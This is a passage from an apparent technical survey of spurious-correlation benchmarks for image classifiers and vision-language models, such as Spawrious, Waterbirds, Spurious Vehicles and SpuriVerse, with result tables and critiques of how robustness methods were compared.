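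The seventh method comes from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021). It requires a mask of the object in every training image, which it uses to make two kinds of new images. "Factual" images keep the object and change the background, and the network learns to give them the original label. "Counterfactual" images keep the background and fill in the object's area, and a penalty discourages the network from giving them the original label. The training loss adds one term for each kind of new image to the ordinary classification loss. Roder and Schweighofer used the true bird masks on Waterbirds and SAM3's masks on Spawrious. They also replaced the method's original infilling network with AOT-GAN so that differences in infilling quality would not decide the comparison.

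The retest also included three zero-shot models, which classify the images without training on the benchmark. CLIP picks the class name that best fits the picture. SAM3 searches the picture for each class and picks the one whose mask covers the largest area. Qwen3-VL-Thinking takes a picture and a question and reasons before it answers. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction.

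### Worst-group accuracy on Spawrious

Roder and Schweighofer used the names in the released code for the many-to-many versions, which the table writes in lower case.

| Version | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | CORAL | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 89.1% | 89.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| O2O-Medium | 34.5% | 45.2% | 54.9% | 43.0% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
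| O2O-Hard | 71.7% | 64.5% | 80.1% | 71.0% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| m2m_easy | 81.1% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 81.4% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| m2m_medium | 50.7% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| m2m_hard | 51.3% | 39.1% | 47.1% | 49.8% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Average | 63.1% | 60.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

AutoBackSwap and the method of Chang and colleagues, which both separate the object from its background, lead the rest by at least 12 points on average. They score about the same, and on m2m_hard AutoBackSwap's scores varied by 6.6 points between runs, more than the gap between the two methods. AutoBackSwap needs less annotation, since it learns from coarse labels on 400 images while the method of Chang and colleagues needs a mask for every training image. On O2O-Easy, neither AutoBackSwap nor DFR did noticeably better than ERM.

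Minority images helped GroupDRO outperform ERM. On the one-to-one versions, where a few images of each breed share a common background, GroupDRO beat ERM by an average of 10.5 points. On the many-to-many versions, which have no such images, it trailed ERM by 3.7 points. DFR beat ERM by 1.3 points on the one-to-one versions but trailed it by 6.1 on the many-to-many versions.

Roder and Schweighofer write that all methods do similarly well in the one-to-one setting because the shared background partly breaks the correlation. That holds for O2O-Easy but not for O2O-Medium, where worst-group accuracy ranges from 34.5% to 72.5%. ERM's average accuracy on O2O-Medium was 80.8%, so the three breeds other than its worst must have averaged about 96%, and one breed accounts for most of its errors. O2O-Medium is the version that tests corgis in snow, a background absent from the training images. AutoBackSwap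 can make composites for the other three test pairings but has no snow background for the corgis. The published averages do not show whether corgis are the breed that fails.

Heavy augmentation did the most damage, lowering ERM's worst-group accuracy on O2O-Easy from 89.1% to 31.6% while accuracy on validation images stayed about the same. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthens the bias toward the background. CutMix could do this, since it may paste in a rectangle that shows only jungle and still label the image as part bulldog. They did not test the three added techniques separately.

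### ERM in 2023 and in 2026

The 2023 paper reported average accuracy, so the comparison has to use average accuracy too. For the many-to-many versions, it should also match the pairings of breed and background, because the paper and the code use the same names for different pairings. The table gives ERM's ResNet50 scores, with the 2023 figures matched in two ways, assuming either that they follow the pairings listed in the paper or that they follow the names in the code.

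| Training backgrounds | ERM, 2026 | ERM, 2023, by the paper's list | ERM, 2023, by the code's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 93.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| O2O-Medium | 80.8% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| O2O-Hard | 87.9% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Bulldog and dachshund: desert, mountain; labrador and corgi: dirt, jungle (m2m_easy) | 93.0% | 53.1% | 83.8% |
| Bulldog and dachshund: beach, snow; labrador and corgi: mountain, desert (m2m_medium) | 80.4% | 58.7% | 53.1% |
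| Bulldog and dachshund: dirt, jungle; labrador and corgi: snow, beach (m2m_hard) | 74.9% | 83.8% | 58.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 70.2% | 70.2% |

If the 2023 scores follow the paper's list, ERM gained 40 points on one pairing and lost 9 on another. If they follow the code's names, it gained 9, 27 and 16 points. Gains on all three pairings are more plausible, which adds to the earlier signs that the 2023 scores belong to the pairings in the code. The averages are the same either way, since both matchings use the same six numbers.

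On average, ERM scored 14.9 points higher in 2026 than in 2023. This puts ordinary training above every method in the 2023 ResNet50 comparison, where CORAL had the highest published average, 77.5%. AutoBackSwap's average accuracy of 92.3% is 22 points above the 2023 ERM score but only seven points above the ERM score that Roder and Schweighofer obtained themselves, so using the 2023 baseline would triple the method's apparent benefit.

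CORAL's lead over ERM on ResNet50 shrank from 7.3 points in 2023 to 0.8 in 2026. The two implementations align different sets of images, so this is not an exact replication. But the new gap resembles what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on other datasets, where none of fourteen carefully tuned methods beat ERM by more than one point.

Better tuning is one likely reason for the higher baseline. Lynch and colleagues tuned on images drawn from the same mixture as the training data, which could hardly reveal reliance on the background. Roder and Schweighofer tuned by hand on O2O-Easy, using both worst-group and average accuracy on validation images, and reused the settings on the other versions. They tried a comparable number of settings for each method, all with the same random seed. If their validation images included all four breeds on the shared beach background, worst-group accuracy would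 have been low for a network that relied on the background.

The pretrained weights could matter just as much. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* reports that an ordinary ResNet50 scored 87.4% on Spawrious with ImageNet weights from timm and 71.4% with those from torchvision. This 16-point difference is about as large as the gap between the two ERM baselines. Nobody has varied the weights and the tuning separately on the six standard versions, so the share of the improvement due to each is unknown. The 2023 scores came from one particular training recipe, and ERM can exceed them.

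### Waterbirds without its minority images

The Waterbirds training set normally contains 240 images that break the correlation, 5% of the total. Roder and Schweighofer trained every method both with and without these images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet50.

| Method | With minority images | Without minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
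| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

ERM's two scores are close to the 73.8% and 38.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for the same two conditions in 2022, so the drop is not specific to one laboratory. DFR fell from second place to last. Without minority images, all four robustness methods that reweight or align the training images did worse than ordinary training.

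With minority images, AutoBackSwap is not clearly better than older methods. It scored 93.0%, about the same as the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR. GroupDRO scored 82.2%, nine points below its score in their paper, which suggests that its settings were not ideal here. The main evidence for AutoBackSwap is that its score fell by less than one point without the minority images.

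The ranking held when Roder and Schweighofer replaced the ResNet50 with a vision transformer. Without minority images, ERM scored 21.4%, the method of Chang and colleagues 45.5% and AutoBackSwap 89.8%. They adapted the settings to the transformer with a general recipe and did not retune them, so poor settings may partly explain the low baseline scores.

### Why reweighting cannot replace missing images

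Most work on group robustness assumes that every group is present in the training data. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) explicitly defines its problem as one where the groups are unequal in size but none is empty. A simplified last layer shows how important this assumption is.

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose the network has already learned two clean features: a bird feature that always equals y, and a background feature that is +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer adds them with weights a and c. The output is y(a + c) when the background matches the bird and y(a − c) on minority images, where it doesn't. The classifier therefore gets minority images right only if a is larger than c.

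Let φ be the loss, a convex function that falls as the strength of the correct answer grows, and let m be the share of minority images in the data for the last layer. The average loss is

$$L(a,c) = (1-m)\,\varphi(a+c) + m\,\varphi(a-c)$$

DFR uses a balanced set, so m = ½. Because φ is convex, the average of φ(a + c) and φ(a − c) is at least φ(a), and it equals φ(a) when c = 0. The best weight on the background is therefore zero for any weight on the bird. GroupDRO gives the same result because it minimizes the larger of the two losses, φ(a − |c|), which is also smallest at c = 0.

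Without minority images, m = 0 and the loss is φ(a + c), which depends only on the sum of the weights. A layer with a = 3 and c = 0 therefore fits the training data as well as one with a = 0 and c = 3, but the first classifies every minority image correctly and the second misclassifies them all. Reweighting does not help, because it only scales the loss of images in the training set. GroupDRO does not help either, because it minimizes the largest loss among the groups in the training set, and the background predicts the class correctly in all of them.

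Something other than the training labels must then determine which feature the classifier relies on. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, for example, the classifier relies more on whichever feature has the larger numerical values, so it relies on the background if that feature is stronger. This may be why DFR scored below ERM on the reduced Waterbirds, since fitting a new last layer only to matching images does nothing to preserve the weight that ERM had given to the bird. Roder and Schweighofer do not investigate the difference.

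Methods that look for hard examples have the same problem. AFR gives extra weight to images on which the first network did badly, and on the usual Waterbirds many of these are minority images. Without the minority images, the hard images are those with unusual or partly hidden birds, and emphasizing them doesn't teach the network to ignore the background. CORAL penalizes differences between images with the two kinds of background. In the reduced set, all pictures with water show waterbirds and all pictures with land show landbirds, so the penalty also applies to differences between the two kinds of bird and pushes the network to discard the feature it needs.

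*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* cites a theoretical result that no method can remove a shortcut without some prior assumption about the data. AutoBackSwap and the method of Chang and colleagues assume that the label depends only on certain pixels, which requires masks. AutoBackSwap pastes birds onto land and water with equal probability, which sets m back to ½, so ordinary training then encourages the model to ignore the background.

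Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that the assumption also limits the method. Swapping backgrounds does not address misleading cues on the object itself, and good results on background shifts do not show that a classifier is robust in other ways.

### How Roder and Schweighofer built Spurious Vehicles

Spurious Vehicles has the same many-to-many structure as Spawrious, but its classes are sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, and its contexts are urban, highway, rural and off-road. In training, two vehicle types share two contexts, and the other two types share the remaining two. At test time, the two pairs of vehicle types swap contexts.

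FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model released two years after Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated the Spurious Vehicles images. It needs only four denoising steps, compared with the 100 used for each Spawrious image. The prompts name the vehicle and the context and ask for consistent framing and viewing angles. The dataset has 256 images for each of its 16 groups, 4,096 in all, at 512 × 512 pixels. Half are for training and validation, and half are for testing. Roder and Schweighofer describe no filter like the caption check in Spawrious.

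The table gives results averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5% | 37.9% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| DFR | 9.2% | 54.9% |
| AFR | 0.1% | 17.9% |
| GroupDRO | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| CORAL | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| AutoBackSwap, learned detector | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| AutoBackSwap, full masks | 90.1% | 96.3% |

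ERM's worst-group accuracy is far below the 25% chance level, so the network was classifying that group by its context. AFR and heavy augmentation are below chance even on average. The order of the failing methods means little, because ERM's worst-group accuracy varied by 11.1 points between runs, more than its average worst-group accuracy, and its lead over GroupDRO could easily be luck. DFR's average accuracy is 17 points above ERM's but its worst-group accuracy is no better, so retraining the last layer helped some groups and left at least one almost entirely misclassified.

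The high scores of the methods with masks are also evidence that the labels are consistent. One classifier's predictions matched the generator's labels on 96.3% of the test images, in contexts where it never saw the real pairing. FLUX.1-schnell must therefore have drawn the vehicle types consistently in nearly every image, though, as with the dogs, the labels could still be wrong.

### Why the failures are worse than on Spawrious

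In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, the same ERM procedure reached average accuracies of 74.9% to 93.0% and worst-group accuracies of 50.7% to 81.1%. On Spurious Vehicles, its average accuracy was 37.9% and its worst-group accuracy was 9.5%. Both datasets pair classes and contexts in the same structure, so the pairing cannot explain the difference. Roder and Schweighofer conclude that the new set is particularly challenging but do not test why.

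Dataset size is an obvious possible explanation. A many-to-many version of Spawrious has 25,344 training images, while Spurious Vehicles has at most 2,048, about a twelfth as many. With fewer examples, a network may come to rely on the context before it learns the finer differences between vehicles. AutoBackSwap learns the four types from 2,048 images, but it also creates many new combinations from them, so its success does not rule out an effect of size on ERM. Training ERM on 256 Spawrious images per group would test for this effect with little compute.

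Once the background no longer predicts the class, the vehicles are not especially hard to tell apart, even though a minivan and an SUV differ less obviously than a dachshund and a bulldog. AutoBackSwap's average accuracy was 95.3% on the vehicles. On the six versions of Spawrious it ranged from 85.7% to 97.0%, and it was below 95.3% on four of them. Pretraining may matter more than how similar the classes look, since it has a large effect on Spawrious scores. ImageNet has far more classes for dog breeds than for types of car, so a network pretrained on it probably starts with better features for dogs.

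Another possible reason is the generator. A newer model may render each context more uniformly, which would make "urban" and "off-road" easier to recognize, so a classifier would be more likely to use them as shortcuts. The request for consistent framing could also reduce the variety of the images. Separating the effect of the generator from that of the subject would require generating the same dogs with FLUX.1-schnell or the same vehicles with Stable Diffusion.

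Tuning may also account for part of the gap. Roder and Schweighofer used settings similar to those for Spawrious because, they reasoned, the datasets have a similar structure. A learning rate or stopping rule that works for 25,000 images may work poorly for 2,000. AutoBackSwap and this dataset also have the same designers, who gave the dataset the kind of cue that their method removes. The argument about missing groups predicts the near-total failure of the other methods, but somebody else still needs to retest the exact numbers.

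### Zero-shot models on generated dogs and pasted birds

The zero-shot models saw none of the training images, so they could not learn the designed correlation. On Spawrious, CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4%, depending on which groups were in the test set. It averaged 84.8% over the six versions, five points more than AutoBackSwap. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored between 72.8% and 85.7%. SAM3 did much worse, at 51.2% to 64.0%. It finds a dog in almost every image when asked for one, but naming the breed is a different ability.

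On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, below ERM's 74.9% and well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Roder and Schweighofer give two reasons for the contrast with Spawrious. Pictures of dogs are common in the training data of models like CLIP, so the Spawrious images resemble what these models were trained on. Spawrious also lacks the strong link between background and class found in Waterbirds.

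Their second reason needs explaining, because Spawrious has a strong correlation by design. That correlation exists only in its training set, which CLIP never used. CLIP learned from web images, where waterbirds do appear on water but corgis have no particular tie to deserts or jungles. The minority groups of Waterbirds therefore contradict a link that CLIP has already learned. For a zero-shot model, Spawrious mainly tests whether it can recognize dog breeds in varied places, and a good score is weak evidence of resistance to spurious correlations. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the related point that high accuracy does not prove that a model is relying on the object. It found that CLIP models remain vulnerable to spurious correlations, and it introduced a separate measure of which image regions a prediction depends on.

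The 31.5% is not a fixed property of CLIP. *Perceptual Grouping* and a later study of image representations measured other zero-shot CLIP results on Waterbirds:

| Group | *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) | *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 88.3% | 92.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 70.1% | 50.7% |
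| Landbird on water | 90.5% | 53.4% |
| Landbird on land | 99.1% | 94.8% |

Such different scores could come from factors such as the size of the model, its training data and the words that describe the classes. Roder and Schweighofer gave CLIP the class names, and "landbird" is rare in captions, which more often name a species. However, the background was also affecting the answers. In both of the other studies, accuracy for each kind of bird is lower on the wrong background. When the 2024 study switched off selected components of CLIP, accuracy rose to about 74% for both minority groups and fell by nine to eleven points for both matching groups.

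CLIP may have a further advantage on Spawrious that Roder and Schweighofer do not discuss. They used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the English-language part of the LAION-5B collection of captioned web images. Lynch and colleagues cite the LAION-5B paper for the training data of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generated the benchmark's dog images. Because the two models' training data overlap, both may have learned similar associations between the word "corgi" and how corgis look. CLIP would then recognize generated corgis more easily than photographs of corgis from elsewhere.

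This is an untested inference from the two training sources. Qwen3-VL-Thinking's good scores suggest that a model can do well without shared data, since dogs are common in any large collection of images. CLIP still misses a fifth of the images in its worst group.

Two experiments could settle how much the overlap contributes. One would compare the same CLIP model's accuracy on photographs of the four breeds in the six locations with its accuracy on the generated images. The other would run the zero-shot models on Spurious Vehicles, whose images come from a different generator. Roder and Schweighofer's results for that dataset cover only trained methods.

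## Generated tests for co-occurring objects and other cues

Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles both pair classes with places. In real photographs, objects also appear with other objects, as dogs do with frisbees, and a classifier can rely on these pairings as it does on backgrounds. UrbanCars tests for this by pasting a hydrant or a cow beside the car at a fixed correlation strength. Generating such pairs from text is harder, and most generated tests for objects leave the training data unchanged. They add a cue to the test image or remove one, which measures whether a classifier relies on that cue but not how training on a controlled correlation affects it.

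### Why objects are harder to control than backgrounds

A Spawrious prompt names one dog and a place, and almost any image of that place is acceptable. When the prompt adds a second object, the generator has to draw both, keep them separate, and draw the labelled one as it would have without the other. The last condition is easy to break. If dogs beside a bed lie down more often than dogs beside a bench, accuracy may change because of the pose rather than the bed.

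*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fairly recent generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, draws the objects a prompt asks for. Its test set, STRANGE-Bench, has 5,523 generated scenes, each with one main object and up to five others. A planning program, usually a language model, lays out the objects and writes a caption giving their positions, and the generator draws the scene. SAM3, which checks the images for the requested objects, found 89.5% of them on the first attempt. If the misses were independent, about 80% of two-object scenes and 51% of six-object scenes would contain every requested object.

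Other detectors then rejected scenes with unrequested objects. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes entered the benchmark, partly because the sets were trimmed to equal size. Unrequested objects are a serious problem for a test of context because they can bring back the context that the designer wanted to exclude.

Image generators also introduce correlations that nobody planned. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) trained classifiers on images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from ordinary captions. Their method for finding misleading cues showed that one classifier recognized trains by the railway tracks.

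One way around these problems is to generate each object alone. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) does this with DALL-E 3, discards faulty images by hand, and then uses a program to combine two objects in one scene. This gives exact control over which objects appear together, but the result is again a composite, with the drawbacks of composites.

### Setting a correlation and editing a cue

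In Spawrious, the designer sets the correlation between class and background before training. Varying its strength shows how a model's reliance on the background grows with the correlation, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

An editing test starts from a finished model. It compares images that are alike except for one cue, which points to a wrong answer:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy without the cue} - \text{accuracy with the cue}$$

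A large Δ means the cue misleads the model. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) contains generated pairs of this kind, whose images differ only as their captions do. The approach works even for models trained on billions of web images, where nobody can count how often the cue and the answer appeared together. Without that count, Δ cannot distinguish a model trained on a strong correlation from one that quickly learned a weak correlation. Δ also cannot be used to compare robustness methods fairly unless the models had the same training data.

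### Removing an object from a photograph

In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) tested models that search a collection of sentences for the one that best describes a picture. When they erased the frisbee from a photograph of dogs, CLIP still retrieved a sentence about two dogs sharing a frisbee.

Their program takes a photograph with at least two kinds of object, erases every object of one kind, and fills the gaps with an inpainting network. It removes one kind alone only if the erased boxes cover less than 40% of the area of every other kind. If the boxes cover more than 80% of another kind's area, it removes that kind too. The erased area must stay below 70% of the picture.

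The table gives the share of edited photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs, for which the top retrieved sentence was correct. A sentence counts as correct if it mentions an object still in the picture and none that the program removed.

| Model | As released | Trained on MS-COCO | Trained on MS-COCO plus edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++ | not applicable | 56.0% | 59.8% |
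| CLIP | 58.6% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| BLIP | 60.2% | 65.3% | 71.6% |

For the last column, Kim and colleagues edited training photographs in the same way and deleted the matching words from the captions, so "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over". Adding 45,467 such pairs raised CLIP's score by ten points and barely changed its ordinary retrieval accuracy. On Flickr30k, which is smaller and labels only four kinds of object, CLIP gained just 1.2 points and BLIP scored slightly below its released version.

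The improved models were trained on pictures edited with the same program as the test pictures, so they might have learned to recognize its traces. This is unlikely, because CLIP scored 69.1% after training on pictures with the gap filled by a patch of average color and 70.1% after training on inpainted ones. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the inpainting network.

The scores reflect more than reliance on context. A sentence also fails if it mentions nothing in the picture, and models that were better at ordinary retrieval scored higher here too. Scores for the same photographs before editing would have separated the two kinds of failure, but the main results do not include them.

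Kim and colleagues varied one quantity, the number of edited pairs. The score rose steeply until there was about one edited pair for every ten originals, and it levelled off above one in five. The number of edited pairs sets the amount of repair, while the correlation comes from how often objects appear together in MS-COCO and in the web images used to train CLIP. The design can therefore show that a model reports objects that are absent from an image, but not how strong a co-occurrence must be before it does so.

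### Generating the cue without the object

An editing test can also show only the cue. Spurious ImageNet contains 7,500 photographs, 75 for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The photographs lack the class's object but show something that classifiers associate with it. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a red flower "hummingbird" even when there is no bird in it.

MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, noticed that many of these photographs mislead one classifier but not another. They wanted an unlimited supply of images that mislead several. For each of six classes, they picked six photographs that fooled all four of their classifiers and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on them, using a method called DreamBooth that teaches a generator a new subject from a few examples. Their training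 loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LDM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFSL}}$$

The first term is the ordinary error in predicting noise, measured on the six photographs. The second is the same error on images the generator made before fine-tuning, which keeps it from losing what it had already learned. The third, which is new, compares the six photographs with the earlier images using the internal features of a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input.

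They then generated 75 images per class, without selecting the best, and counted how often each classifier named the class whose object was supposed to be absent. The table gives averages over the six classes.

| Classifier | Spurious ImageNet photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older weights | 65.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet50, newer weights | 69.3% | 83.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 83.8% | 91.3% |
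| ViT-B/16 | 58.0% | 91.9% |

Part of this increase comes from the selection, because the generator learned only from photographs that had fooled these four classifiers, while the comparison column covers all 75 photographs of each class. A fifth classifier not used in the selection would have better tested whether the images mislead classifiers in general.

The evidence for the new loss term is weak. Training the text encoder along with the rest of the generator raised the average from 69.1% to 91.2%. Adding the new term gave an average of 83.6%, 93.8% or 88.3%, depending on its weight κ, with no consistent direction. The 88.3% matches the average of the table, so the main results seem to come from a setting that did worse than leaving the term out.

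The researchers also asked for the cue in new places, such as a beach or a market. Images that clearly showed the new place no longer fooled all the classifiers, while other images with blurred backgrounds still did. This matters for building training sets from such images, because setting a correlation requires a cue that the designer can put into any scene.

ImageNet's photographers and collectors created the link between red flowers and hummingbirds, so its strength is not controlled in this study and is unknown. The images can show whether a cue alone is enough to trigger a class, but not how much the cue matters when the object is also in the picture, as it usually is in Spawrious.

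### SpuriVerse: cues that mislead vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so they have no fixed list of classes to pair with contexts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. It attributed 1,717 of these mistakes to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. One example is a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

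For each of the 194 questions, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. Stable Diffusion generated ten images for each description, and people checked that the images matched. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue. This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. About a third involve objects that commonly appear together. For example, ski poles can lead a model to answer that someone walking is skiing.

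A thirty-point gap is a difference of only three images out of ten. If a model answered correctly half the time regardless of what the picture showed, chance would produce a gap that large in 13% of cases for a single model, and in up to a third of cases for at least one of three models. The filter passed 64% of the candidates, so most of the cues probably mislead models, but some may have passed by chance.

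Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

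The best score on the original pictures was 35.0%, so every model did worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the cue, but the original questions were chosen from those GPT-4o got wrong, so they would be hard for other reasons too. This selection also nearly guarantees GPT-4o's very low score. The fairest comparison would be between the generated pictures with and without the cue, but the main results don't include scores for the pictures without it.

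Each of the 124 questions is worth 0.8 percentage points, and the scores are not very stable. Llama-3.2-11B scored 37.9% in the first version of the paper and 25.3% in the final version. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Telling the models to look for misleading cues helped more than asking them to reason step by step. In a separate run, it raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%.

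### Fine-tuning on misleading images

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on others, so the models could not succeed by memorizing particular cues. They repeated this with five random splits, each with about 25 original questions for testing.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, original pictures | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, original pictures | Llama, ordinary questions |
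|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original pictures with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen cues, to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, and Llama's fell by nearly 17.

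To study this trade-off, Yang and colleagues varied the share of misleading examples in the fine-tuning set from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, replacing whole types of cue with ordinary questions and keeping the set the same size. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on pictures with misleading cues and less accurate on ordinary questions. The 0% and 100% settings are nearly the same experiments as the "ordinary questions" and "generated pictures with misleading cues" rows of the table. From one to the other, Qwen's accuracy rises by 44 points on original pictures and falls by about 13 on ordinary questions.

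Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that some of their accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. But the most striking cue suggests the wrong answer in every misleading example, so the models could instead have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the obvious answer. This would help on unseen cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Yang and colleagues already had generated pictures with and without the cue, and fine-tuning on both kinds would help to tell the two explanations apart.

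The sweep varies the proportion of cue types in the SpuriVerse fine-tuning set that mislead, whatever the cue or the answer. This differs from the correlation strengths of 97% and 87% in Spawrious, which describe how often one breed appears with one background. The models also already have correlations of unknown strength from their original training. Raising the SpuriVerse share increases both the variety of cues and the number of misleading pictures. The sweep measures how much corrective training changes a model, while the test with and without a cue varies whether the cue is present.

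### Measuring how often objects occur together

Gairola and colleagues neither set the correlation nor ignored its strength. They measured it in MS-COCO, on which several of their models had trained. For two kinds of object a and b, they computed the normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 0 if the objects appear together as often as expected by chance, and approaches 1 if they always appear together. If toasters appeared in 10 of 1,000 photographs, microwaves in 20 and both in 8, the score would be 0.76.

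STRANGE-Bench pairs each main object with typical partners, which have a high co-occurrence score in the MS-COCO training photographs, atypical partners, which have a low one, or partners that never appear with it there. Gairola and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3, a vision transformer, on those photographs to identify objects. With ordinary training, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, was 89.7 with typical partners, 67.5 with atypical ones and 62.6 with partners never seen with the main object. When the main object stood alone, the scores for the typical and atypical sets were almost equal.

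They also checked whether the generator had drawn unusual scenes badly. People who listed the objects they saw found 98.3% of the main objects in scenes without partners and 97.3% in scenes with never-seen partners. DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0% on the same task. This comparison used an early version of the benchmark, but it is good evidence that the model, not the images, causes the drop.

The gap between typical and atypical partners was 5.5 points on real photographs and 22.2 on generated scenes. The generated scenes are a harsher test because they can include pairs of objects that never occur together in real photographs. The measured scores can be used to relate a model's errors to the co-occurrences in its training data, although nobody retrained the same model with one pair of objects made more or less common.

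### The missing training set

A search found no generated training set that pairs object classes with co-occurring objects at stated correlation strengths. The closest is SpuCoSun, by Joshi and colleagues, but its classes are scenes, so it does not test whether one object helps a classifier identify another.

Researchers have more often generated such pairs to weaken a correlation. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) adds pictures of dogs with beds to a training set in which beds usually appear with cats. Gairola and colleagues paste extra objects into training photographs, favoring objects that rarely appear with the main one. With their settings, an object that never appears with the main one in MS-COCO is nearly six times as likely to be pasted in as one that appears with it as often as expected by chance. Their method does not fix the share of images in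 which two objects appear together.

Building the missing training set looks feasible but wasteful. At the 44.6% yield of STRANGE-Bench, matching the 25,344 images in one version of Spawrious would take about 57,000 renders. The designer would also have to check both objects in every image. If the generator left the paired object out of a tenth of the scenes that should contain it, a stated correlation strength of 97% would really be about 87%, a drop as large as the gap between the two training environments of Spawrious.

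## Two audits of what these benchmarks measure

A training set can have exactly the correlation strength its designer states and still make a poor test. All robustness methods might score about the same on it, or the scores might depend more on how well a network knows dog breeds than on how much it uses the background. Two audits looked for such problems in existing benchmarks. Bell and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks agree about which methods work. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, asked whether relying on context lowers a network's accuracy on the test images at all.

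### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell and colleagues took the worst-group accuracies that *Change is Hard* published for 22 training methods and computed the correlation coefficient r between the methods' scores on each pair of datasets. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when the methods that do well on one dataset also do well on the other.

Methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Their scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass, rock and water. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues ruled out a ceiling effect on one dataset because the standard deviation across methods was 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++.

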